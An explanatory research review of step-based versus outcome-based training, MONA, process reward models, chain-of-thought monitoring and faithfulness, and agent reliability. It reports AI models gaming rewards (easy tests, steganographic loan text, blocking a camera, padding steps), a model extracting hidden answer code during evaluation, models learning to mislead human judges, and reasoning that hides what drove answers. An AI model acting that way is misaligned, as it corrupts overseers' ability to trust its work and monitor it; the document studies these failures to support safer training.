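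Professional work is also harder to divide into steps. Suppose a lawyer's memo correctly describes a contract, the other side's breach and the client's losses, but never mentions that the deadline for suing is next week. Every sentence could receive a positive label. A rubric can catch the omission by requiring the memo to mention the deadline. But a fixed rubric may reject a good argument that the rubric's writer did not expect. The USAMO graders could give points for approaches outside their marking scheme. A model that applies a rubric needs similar freedom, though that freedom also gives it more room for error.

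Finally, good decisions do not always lead to good outcomes. In the cafeteria problem, correct arithmetic gives 9 every time. But suppose one treatment helps 70% of patients, another helps 60%, and one patient receives each. The probability that only the better treatment works is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the probability that only the worse one works is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. So when only one patient recovers, 39% of the time (0.18 / 0.46) it is the one who received the worse treatment. Expert feedback on the decision itself avoids this noise if the experts know which treatment is better. If they are wrong, even careful marking will teach the model their mistake, and it may take the results of many patients to reveal it.

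## Is it safer to reward steps than outcomes?

Rewarding steps can be safer if a person judges each action before seeing its consequences and can recognise a bad one. The model being trained then gains nothing by influencing its own later rewards. In a few small experiments, this prevented cheating that ordinary reinforcement learning had produced. The protection is weaker when a learned model judges the steps, because training can reinforce actions that the judge wrongly approves. Developers also have a reason to leave a reasoning model's private reasoning unscored, since they want to use it to detect misbehaviour.

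### The case for supervising process

Stuhlmüller and Byun made an early case for step feedback as a safety measure in Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), also called *Supervise process, not outcomes*. Ought was a research organisation that wanted AI to support careful reasoning, for example in scientific literature reviews. The essay describes a spectrum of machine learning systems. At one end, developers supervise the reasoning directly, after dividing the task into parts that people understand. At the other, they optimise the whole system for its final result.

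People already rely on process when they can't test a result in advance. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them. Archaeologists estimate the age of the first stone tools from the magnetic record in the surrounding sediment, although nobody can compare the estimate with a known date.

Ought argues that AI needs step-by-step supervision for tasks with slow or missing feedback, such as predicting the effects of a vaccine over decades. If developers can train only on outcomes, AI will improve fastest at tasks with quick results, such as persuading people in short conversations.

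The other argument is that outcome training would reward a system for gaming the measure of success. Any such measure records whether things *seem* good, and sometimes they seem good when they aren't. A sufficiently capable system might find it easier to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution than to do the intended work.

Dividing a system into parts does not by itself make it process-based. MuZero, a program that learned chess and Go, has a component that looks like a model of the game. But training optimises all its components together for reward, so that component may not represent the game in a way people can interpret. Uesato and colleagues similarly warn that written reasoning may not represent the reasoning inside the network.

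Ought also predicted strong pressure to train on outcomes. A developer can almost always improve a system's performance on a chosen measure by training the whole system on it, even if the parts then lose their separate meaning. The later spread of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards fits this prediction, at least in mathematics and programming.

### Removing the incentive to tamper

Uesato and colleagues make the safety argument more precise by considering an assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction. The assistant could learn to change what users want so that they are easier to please.

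For example, an assistant recommends articles for five days. Balanced recommendations earn a rating of 7 each day. If the assistant instead spends the first day steering the user towards sensational articles, it gets a 5 that day and a 9 on each of the other four.

| First day's action | Rating for that day | Total over five days |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced recommendations | 7 | 35 |
| Steering the user | 5 | 41 |

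Training on the total of the ratings across all days favours steering the user's preferences, because this raises the ratings on later days. Those higher ratings don't count towards the first day's action if training uses only each action's own rating, so training then favours balanced recommendations. An action may still change the user's preferences by accident, but training does not favour it for that effect.

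Developers could instead keep outcome rewards and penalise any tampering they detect, but some tampering is hard to detect, such as a system changing what its users want. Uesato and colleagues warn that this approach may fix the most noticeable problems and leave subtler ones.

Step feedback removes the incentive only if two conditions hold. First, the evaluator must judge the action itself. If the user waits until Friday to rate Monday's recommendations, the rating partly reflects the outcome. Second, training must credit each action only with its own score. The version of GRPO that uses step scores fails the second condition, because an early step can still get credit for raising the scores of later steps. Uesato and colleagues avoided this in their experiments with a process reward model (PRM) by treating each step as a separate episode.

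Rewarding steps also requires more knowledge from people. A developer can optimise a computer chip's layout using measurements of its area and power consumption, but judging each design decision would require detailed expertise in chip layout.

### Does the safety cost any performance?

Developers may avoid a safety method that makes a model less capable, a drawback called an *alignment tax*. Lightman and colleagues claim that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, because their process reward model chose right answers more often than their outcome reward model. They also call process supervision inherently safer, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse instead of using the outcome as a stand-in for good behaviour.

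The experiment supports the claim about performance better than the claim about safety. The researchers used the feedback only to train reward models, so they could not observe whether process supervision made the model that wrote the solutions behave better. They also say nobody knows how far the result extends beyond mathematics.

The result may well differ outside mathematics. Wrong steps in mathematics usually spoil the answer, but Uesato and colleagues point out that in other work bad behaviour can improve the measured result, for example when manipulation raises user satisfaction. Step feedback could make more difference to safety there, but a model that stops manipulating users may also get a lower satisfaction score, which would make the alignment tax positive by that measure.

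### MONA: an experimental test

*Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces the idea through the writer Holden Karnofsky and Ought to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It notes that the idea is now also called MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) introduced that name in a paper that tested the method experimentally.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at time *t* gets credit for the rewards that follow it. Without discounting, its return is

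*r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + *r*ₜ₊₂ + …

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval:

*r*ₜ + *a*ₜ,

where *a*ₜ is the overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how useful the action will be. The optimisation is short-sighted, but the overseer can look far ahead. An assistant can therefore still learn to make a plan or collect information, provided that the overseer can see why this would help.

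The researchers compared the two methods in three settings. The first two used language models and had two steps each, and the third was a longer task in a simple grid world.

| Setting | Intended behaviour | What ordinary reinforcement learning produced |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write good tests, then write code that passes them | Tests that were too easy to pass |
| Loan applications | Reach a decision without using a sensitive characteristic of the applicant | Text that carried the characteristic in a hidden form |
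| Moving boxes | Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocking the camera, then pushing in more boxes |

MONA prevented the cheating in all three tasks. In the programming task, ordinary training rewarded the model for writing easy tests because the code it wrote later was more likely to pass them. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests depended on how good they looked to the overseer, so the model gained nothing later by making them easy. The overseer did not have to detect the cheating for this to work.

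But MONA can also lose good strategies along with bad ones. In chess, a sacrifice may lead to a win twenty moves later. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover such a move by winning games with it, whereas MONA rewards the move only if the overseer recognises its value beforehand. Better tools for the overseer could reduce this loss. Ought suggests a similar approach for a business adviser, in which a human supervisor uses AI tools to assess each decision thoroughly before anyone acts on it.

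These experiments show that the mechanism can work, but they involve few steps and simple forms of cheating. They do not show how much less capable MONA would make an agent on a task lasting days. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. If an overseer gives high approval to a bad test because it looks thorough, the model will learn to write more tests like it.

### Exploiting the step scorer

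PRMs have the same weakness, even if training optimizes only one step ahead. Removing the incentive to tamper with future feedback does not correct mistakes in the feedback on the current step.

How developers combine step scores can make this worse. Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards over time, so steps that only restate the problem can raise the total, as they did when Setlur and colleagues used Q-values as rewards. In the following example, each useful step scores 0.90 and each restatement scores 0.95.

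| Response | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Four useful steps that solve the problem | 3.60 | 0.90 |
| The same four steps and six restatements | 9.30 | 0.90 |
| Ten restatements and no answer | 9.50 | 0.95 |

When the reward is the sum of the step scores, padding a sound solution more than doubles that reward. If scores can be negative, the sum can instead reward a model for stopping early.

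*Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025) identifies adding up step scores as the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. In its method, the value of a step is the lowest score among that step and those that follow, instead of their sum, so extra steps can't raise the value.

In tests on three base models, training with the sum collapsed almost immediately. With the minimum, models trained on PRM scores reasoned about as well as those trained on checkable answers, and reached that level in about 30% as many training steps.

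In the table, the minimum still ranks ten restatements above a complete solution, because the PRM gave the restatements slightly higher scores. An answer check would catch this. Cheng and colleagues got their best results when they added checkable rewards for about a tenth of the training data. Trained this way, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks. The answer checks protected the training against mistakes in the step scores, so the most reliable method in this study combined process and outcome feedback.

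### Steps that convince people

Replacing the PRM with a person would remove some mistakes, but people also accept convincing errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers within a few minutes. Training on human approval made the answers more convincing without making them more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems.

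These people judged whole answers, so the figures don't measure how often they would accept a wrong step. More time and expertise should help but don't guarantee a correct judgement. Huang and colleagues found critical errors in some olympiad-level proofs that human graders had given full marks.

Lightman and colleagues' labelling instructions offer some protection, because they required labellers to reject any step they could not easily check. A model trained on such labels has less to gain from an impressive but obscure argument. However, the same rule penalises correct steps that are hard to follow, and it does not help with a simple mistake that looks right. For MONA, this means the overseer's approval has to reflect the quality of an action, not only how well the model presents it.

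### Why developers avoid scoring private reasoning

Developers read reasoning models' chains of thought, often with the help of another model, to look for signs of cheating. This works only if the reasoning model continues to write down what it is doing. Researchers have found in experiments that rewarding a model for how acceptable its written reasoning looks can make that reasoning less informative about misbehaviour.

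In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out initial guidelines for reinforcement learning. Safety cases, also used in aviation and nuclear power, are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also recommends live monitoring for misaligned actions, with alerts that can automatically pause a training run. The guidelines do not cover the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

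Keeping graders away from the reasoning has proved hard in practice. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined one set of failures in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Graders could see the chains of thought during part of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and the reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make monitoring less reliable.

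Anthropic has had similar problems. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. Anthropic disclosed the error, which also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, in a risk report on Claude Mythos. An earlier error had exposed far fewer of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after the earlier error to prevent another.

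### Do the two positions conflict?

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI praised process supervision because it rewards a chain of thought that people endorse. Taken literally, this conflicts with the company's 2026 guidelines, which said that automated graders should not see the chain of thought. Under that rule, developers could not use a process reward model to reward a model's private reasoning during reinforcement learning.

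Much of the conflict comes from a change in what "chain of thought" means. The solutions in the 2023 study were the model's complete response, written in steps for a reader to check. Reasoning models usually write private reasoning first and then a separate answer. Developers can apply different rules to the reasoning, the answer, and any actions the model takes.

| What the model produces | Reason to score it | Main risk of scoring it |
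|---|---|---|
| An action, such as running a command | It has direct consequences | The evaluator may not foresee them |
| A submitted proof or explanation | Users rely on its steps | The model may learn to write convincing errors |
| Private working | It could teach better reasoning | The working may reveal less about misbehaviour |

DeepSeekMath-V2 shows how the first two concerns can be reconciled in mathematics. Its verifier scores the submitted proof, including the soundness of the argument. Under MONA, an overseer can likewise judge an action and any explanation submitted with it. Neither method requires scoring the model's private reasoning, so neither has to reward how that reasoning looks.

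DeepSeek-R1 is a less clear case. Its training did reward a property of the written reasoning, which was keeping to one language. This makes the text easier to read and is a much weaker demand than asking the reasoning to appear honest or harmless. There is no evidence here that the reward made R1 harder to monitor.

Scoring only a model's answers may still affect its private reasoning, because the same network writes both. If training teaches the model to leave certain things out of its answers, it may leave them out of its reasoning too. Developers who don't score the reasoning therefore still need to test whether it remains informative.

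Researchers still disagree about whether to use step feedback on a model's private reasoning. It could reduce errors or wasted effort, and researchers who score progress with PRMs have reported faster learning. But developers may lose evidence they need when the model misbehaves. That evidence may matter little on a school mathematics problem with a reliable answer check, but it matters much more for an agent that can run code or use the internet.

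Leaving a model's private chain of thought unscored may not keep it monitorable indefinitely. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied two indirect measures of monitorability. One is how well models can reason without writing anything down, which improved in models that were better at predicting text and with some changes in architecture. The other is how much models can control what they write in their chains of thought, which reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes from them that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

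## How reliable are trained models on long tasks?

As of late 2026, the strongest models can complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person days, but their reliability varies greatly with the kind of work. One model broke into the same simulated company network in all twelve attempts, while agents succeeded less than half the time on OpenAI's own research tasks of two to four hours.

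### Three measures of reliability

The simplest measure of reliability is average accuracy, the share of attempts that succeed. A stricter measure, pass^*k*, is the share of tasks on which a model succeeds in all *k* attempts. A third is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate.

Models with the same average accuracy can differ widely on the second measure. Suppose three models each attempt the same 100 tasks and succeed 90% of the time on average.

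| Where the failures fall | All 3 attempts succeed | All 10 attempts succeed | At least 1 of 10 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 90% success rate | 73% | 35% | Almost 100% |
| 80 tasks always succeed, 20 succeed half the time | 82.5% | 80% | Almost 100% |
| 90 tasks always succeed, 10 never do | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The model in the first row has a 0.9^10, or 35%, chance of succeeding in all ten attempts at any given task. The model in the last row gets the same result every time it repeats a task. A benchmark that runs each task once cannot distinguish these models. The last model is easier to work with if its user can learn which ten tasks it fails. The first is better if a program can check the result, because a second attempt will usually succeed after a failure.

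*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (April 2026) reports that Agent S3, a GPT-5-based agent that operates a computer through its screen, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten. It therefore solved about 42% of the tasks in some attempts but not others. The paper traces this variation to randomness during execution, ambiguous instructions and differences in how the agent approaches the task. More training may not help with ambiguous instructions, since two runs can follow the same request in different but reasonable ways.

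*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency in an agent's outcomes from consistency in the steps it takes and in the time and money it uses. An agent that always succeeds may still be hard to audit if it works differently each time, or hard to budget for if its costs vary. Consistency also has to be considered together with accuracy, because an agent that fails every time has consistent outcomes.

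### How long a task can models complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each agent six times on every task. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%. Both horizons are measured in human working time, not in how long an agent can work without help. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

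The 50% horizon has grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In May, METR added a result of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

Horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. Naam (2026), a writer and investor, gives the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview as 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a quarter of the 50% figure or less. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the type of curve that METR uses becomes

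success rate = 1 / (1 + *t*/16),

where *t* is the human time in hours. The predicted success rate is 94% for a one-hour task, and it reaches 99% only for tasks of about 10 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

The longest horizons are the least certain. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used for Mythos Preview. When METR (2026) introduced that suite, Time Horizon 1.1, it contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not complete. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the figures for how long humans take are more often guesses for long tasks.

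Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans affect METR's time horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also averages only the successful human attempts, and taking the failed ones into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

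Cheating can also distort measured horizons. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated attempts to cheat. It detected these attempts more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. If nobody notices, such a run counts as a success, so a model's horizon can grow because it has become better at finding loopholes.

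METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons continue to double roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal does not give a success rate for the working-week figure, and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

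### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Horizons at 50% and 80% say little about other success rates unless the curve between them follows a known rule. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple one: an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human task time. This is the assumption behind *p*^*n*, with minutes in place of steps. If *H* is the 50% horizon, then

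success rate = 0.5^(*t*/*H*).

If an agent's chance of failing were the same in every minute of a task, an agent that completes half of two-hour tasks would complete a quarter of four-hour tasks and 80% of 39-minute tasks. Ord found that this rule fitted METR's early data well.

He abandoned it in February 2026. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he describes an analysis by Gus Hamilton that allows the risk to change with task length:

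success rate = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*c*),

where λ sets the time scale. The risk is constant if *c* is 1 and falls over time if *c* is below 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply for a model and a person with the same 50% horizon.

| Task length, compared with the 50% horizon | Constant risk (*c* = 1) | AI agents (*c* = 0.6) | People (*c* = 0.37) |
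|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |

The constant-risk rule therefore overestimates reliability on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. Newer models improved mostly by lowering the risk throughout, with little change in *c*.

The average risk of failure per minute can fall over time even if the agent does not become more careful as it works. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half 0.1%. The average risk starts at 0.55%. After 200 minutes, most attempts at the risky tasks have failed, and the average risk among the attempts still running is 0.23%, although no individual task has become safer.

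METR's repeated runs suggest that tasks differ in this way. METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. These task lengths were close to the agent's 50% horizon at the time. If the agent were equally likely to fail every task of the same length, it would succeed in all six attempts on fewer than 7% of these tasks and fail in all six on fewer than 5%. GPT-5's failures were much more concentrated in particular tasks than that, as in the lower rows of the first table.

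The choice of formula for the curve matters most when failure has serious consequences. Hamilton's formula fits the data about as well as METR's, but its 99% horizons, the task lengths at which it predicts a model will succeed 99% of the time, are only a twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's formula but considers the true values deeply uncertain.

### Carrying out a plan that is already known

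METR's tasks combine planning, knowledge and execution, so a failed run does not show which one went wrong. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) suggested that agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with single steps. Sinha and colleagues tested execution by itself in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025).

The researchers gave the model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. In each turn, they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. Suppose "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5. If the total is 30, "apple" raises it to 42, and "chair" then lowers it to 37. The model gets all the knowledge it needs from the dictionary and the plan from the list of words, so it only has to carry out the plan.

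Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. This is why the researchers call diminishing returns an illusion. As the *p*^*n* formula implies, a gain too small to notice on a short test can greatly extend a long run.

Accuracy per step also fell as the run continued. The researchers judged each update against the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later steps wrong. The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the model's earlier errors. To separate the two effects, they replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of mistakes and measured its accuracy at the same later turn.

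The model made more mistakes when its history contained more of them, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. Length alone caused some of the decline in accuracy, but the earlier errors added to it. Larger models showed the effect too. One explanation is that a language model learns to continue text plausibly, and another wrong sum is a plausible continuation of a record full of them.

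Reasoning models were much less affected by errors in the history. When Qwen3 models wrote a chain of thought before each answer, these errors no longer lowered their accuracy. Reinforcement learning may have helped by rewarding correct answers instead of likely continuations. Removing earlier chains of thought from the history may also have helped by making each turn less dependent on previous ones.

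Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Without a chain of thought, even very large models had trouble combining a few lookups and additions, while GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 1,000 steps. This fits the theory that writing out steps gives a model more sequential computation. However, the task needs no judgement, and real agents could do the sums with a short program.

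### A million steps without an error

A developer can also make a model reliable on long tasks by changing how it is used. Meyerson and colleagues tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. To have an even chance of finishing without a mistake, a model working alone could average only one error per roughly 1.5 million moves.

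Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a separate call to a language model:

1. The call receives the current position, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next one. It does not see the rest of the history.
2. The software discards replies that are too long or wrongly formatted, since these are signs of confusion.
3. Further calls answer the same question until one move is three votes ahead of any other.
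4. The software updates the position and continues with the next move.

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. If the winning move needs a lead of *k* votes and the votes are independent, the chance of choosing the wrong move is

1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*).

For *p* = 0.99, the results are as follows.

| Lead needed | Chance of a wrong move at one step | Chance of no mistakes in 1,048,575 moves |
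|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single vote) | 1 in 100 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes a mistake about 99 times rarer, so very long tasks need only a few more votes per step than short ones. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. Most of the calls were made in those first rounds, since three votes per move already require over three million calls.

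A few moves needed many more rounds of voting than the others, which showed that the votes were not fully independent. If a model misreads a particular position every time, voting confirms the mistake. Discarding suspicious replies reduced this problem, and varying the wording of the question may help too.

The method works because the steps are known in advance. The researchers supplied the strategy, every move has the same form, and the current position contains everything needed to choose the next move. In a software project, nobody can list the steps at the start. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only given what the agent has already tried. Cutting off the history would remove information the agent needs. Voting is also harder when several different next steps are reasonable, and it cannot correct a bad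 plan.

### Consistency and ordinary work in 2026

Some newer models complete long tasks reliably. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Astra's completion times varied, with the fastest run taking 5 hours and 18 minutes and the median about 15 hours. Twelve successes still leave some uncertainty, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. The test also covered only one task, which had a clear sign of success.

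Results on ordinary work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. The average success rate therefore predicts little about success on any one kind of task.

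Naam calculated 80% horizons from company data of this kind and got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He compares them with estimates based on METR's trend that are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of this gap comes from how each side counts time. METR's human times are for people new to the task, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster, but even a tenfold difference would not close the gap. The benchmark figures in his comparison are also extrapolated from a general capability index, not measured directly.

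Results also depend on whether a program or a person judges the work. METR designed its original tasks so that a program could score them, and found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. According to Faisal, models in METR's November update had to design AI evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations good enough to use.

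### How much is due to step-by-step training?

Step-by-step training alone cannot explain the growth in time horizons. Horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, years before OpenAI introduced o1. Growth may have sped up since 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but developers were also changing model size, training data and the tools that agents use. The NeurIPS version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. METR did not vary these factors separately.

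The experiment with the running total comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning, because the researchers compared similar models with and without a chain of thought. But the models that reasoned also used more computation for each answer. MAKER shows that the surrounding software can contribute a lot too, since its million moves came from GPT-4.1 mini, which is not a reasoning model.

None of these studies compares feedback on steps with feedback on outcomes, so they do not show whether expert feedback on steps makes a model more reliable on long tasks. To find out, researchers would have to train copies of the same model, one with each kind of feedback, give them the same tools and computation, and run every task several times.

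## Do the written steps show how the answer was reached?

Written steps show how the answer was reached only some of the time. They are most informative when the model needs them to solve the problem, and least informative when it could have answered at once. The text looks much the same in both cases, so researchers test the steps by changing them or the question and checking whether the answer changes.

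### Correct steps and faithful steps

Written steps are faithful if they reflect what determined the answer. Steps can be faithful without being correct, and vice versa.

A model's written steps can all be correct without explaining why it chose its answer. For example, a model might pick option D because D was the answer to every earlier question in the prompt, then write a correct derivation of D.

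*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the reverse. In a multiple-choice question, 30% of a population own a TV, and 24% of those TV owners own at least four. The model had to find the percentage of the whole population that owns at least four, and it correctly calculated 0.24 × 0.3 = 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the working and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The altered step changed the answer, so the model was using it.

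*State over Tokens* (2025) offers one explanation for why a chain of thought may not show how the model reached its answer. The network uses the tokens as stored results, while a person reads them as English, and nothing guarantees that they mean the same thing in both uses.

### Planting a hint

In the most common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint pointing to one option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

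Turpin and colleagues (2023) used biased worked examples as the hint. As Lanham and colleagues describe the results, the model's answers followed the bias, while its chains of thought gave other reasons. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this rules out the possibility that the question affects the answer only through the written steps. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. These models also frequently left out hints they had used, according to *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026). Reasoning models may still be more faithful than other models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three of them were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, though that study tested only one kind of hint.

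Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A network spreads its computation over many parts, and any short text must omit most of it. Many chains of thought that failed the hint test, more than half in some models, were faithful by other measures. The objection is fair as a point about definitions, but a reader who doesn't know that a hint changed the answer will misjudge how far to trust that answer.

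The test also doesn't work if models ignore the hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes an Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less often than earlier models. But all eleven models that Dhoot and colleagues tested in 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8, still followed simple hints more often than chance.

### Cutting or changing the steps

Lanham and colleagues also altered the steps. They had a 175-billion-parameter model write chains of thought for eight sets of multiple-choice questions, then cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, the rest of the chain probably did not affect that answer.

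| Questions | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Average chance that cutting the text changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 44% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% |

The model's answers depended on its written steps for algebra but hardly at all for easy science questions. The LogiQA results show that a model's answers can depend on its steps even when the steps don't help it get more answers right. Inserting mistakes into the steps gave a similar ranking of the tasks by how much the answers depended on the steps.

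Larger models tended to rely on their steps less, probably because a more capable model can answer more of the questions directly. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing steps more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Reliance on the steps also depends on how a model divides up the work. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that corrupting the reasoning changed the answer much more often when the model had split the question into sub-questions.

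*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies this kind of test to 16 recent models, deleting one sentence at a time and measuring how often the answer changes. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the answer changed less than 18% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1 models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, it changed 91% to 93% of the time on GSM8K, but only 36% to 40% of the time when they judged whether a text was positive or negative.

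The low figures are hard to interpret. In the cafeteria problem, the steps are 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Deleting the first step still leaves the answer in the second, even if the model originally needed both. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a stricter design, which corrupts a step and removes everything after it, so no later step can supply the right value. The high figures for the R1 models are stronger evidence. The paper attributes them to reinforcement learning, but the R1 models DeepSeek released at these sizes are distilled, meaning they learned by imitating solutions.

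### Dots in place of steps

Lanham and colleagues replaced their model's chains of thought with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy, as Wei and colleagues had in 2022. If the extra tokens helped only by giving a model more time to compute, the dots should have worked too.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, built a task in which dots do help. The model must decide whether any three codes in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring tens. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three codes qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. With twelve three-digit codes, a small 34-million-parameter transformer got 66% right when it answered at once, which is close to guessing, and 100% with dots before the answer.

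The dots contain no information, but at each one the network performs computations that a reader of the output can't see. It can add a different pair of codes at each dot, and its next layer can search for a third code that completes the sum.

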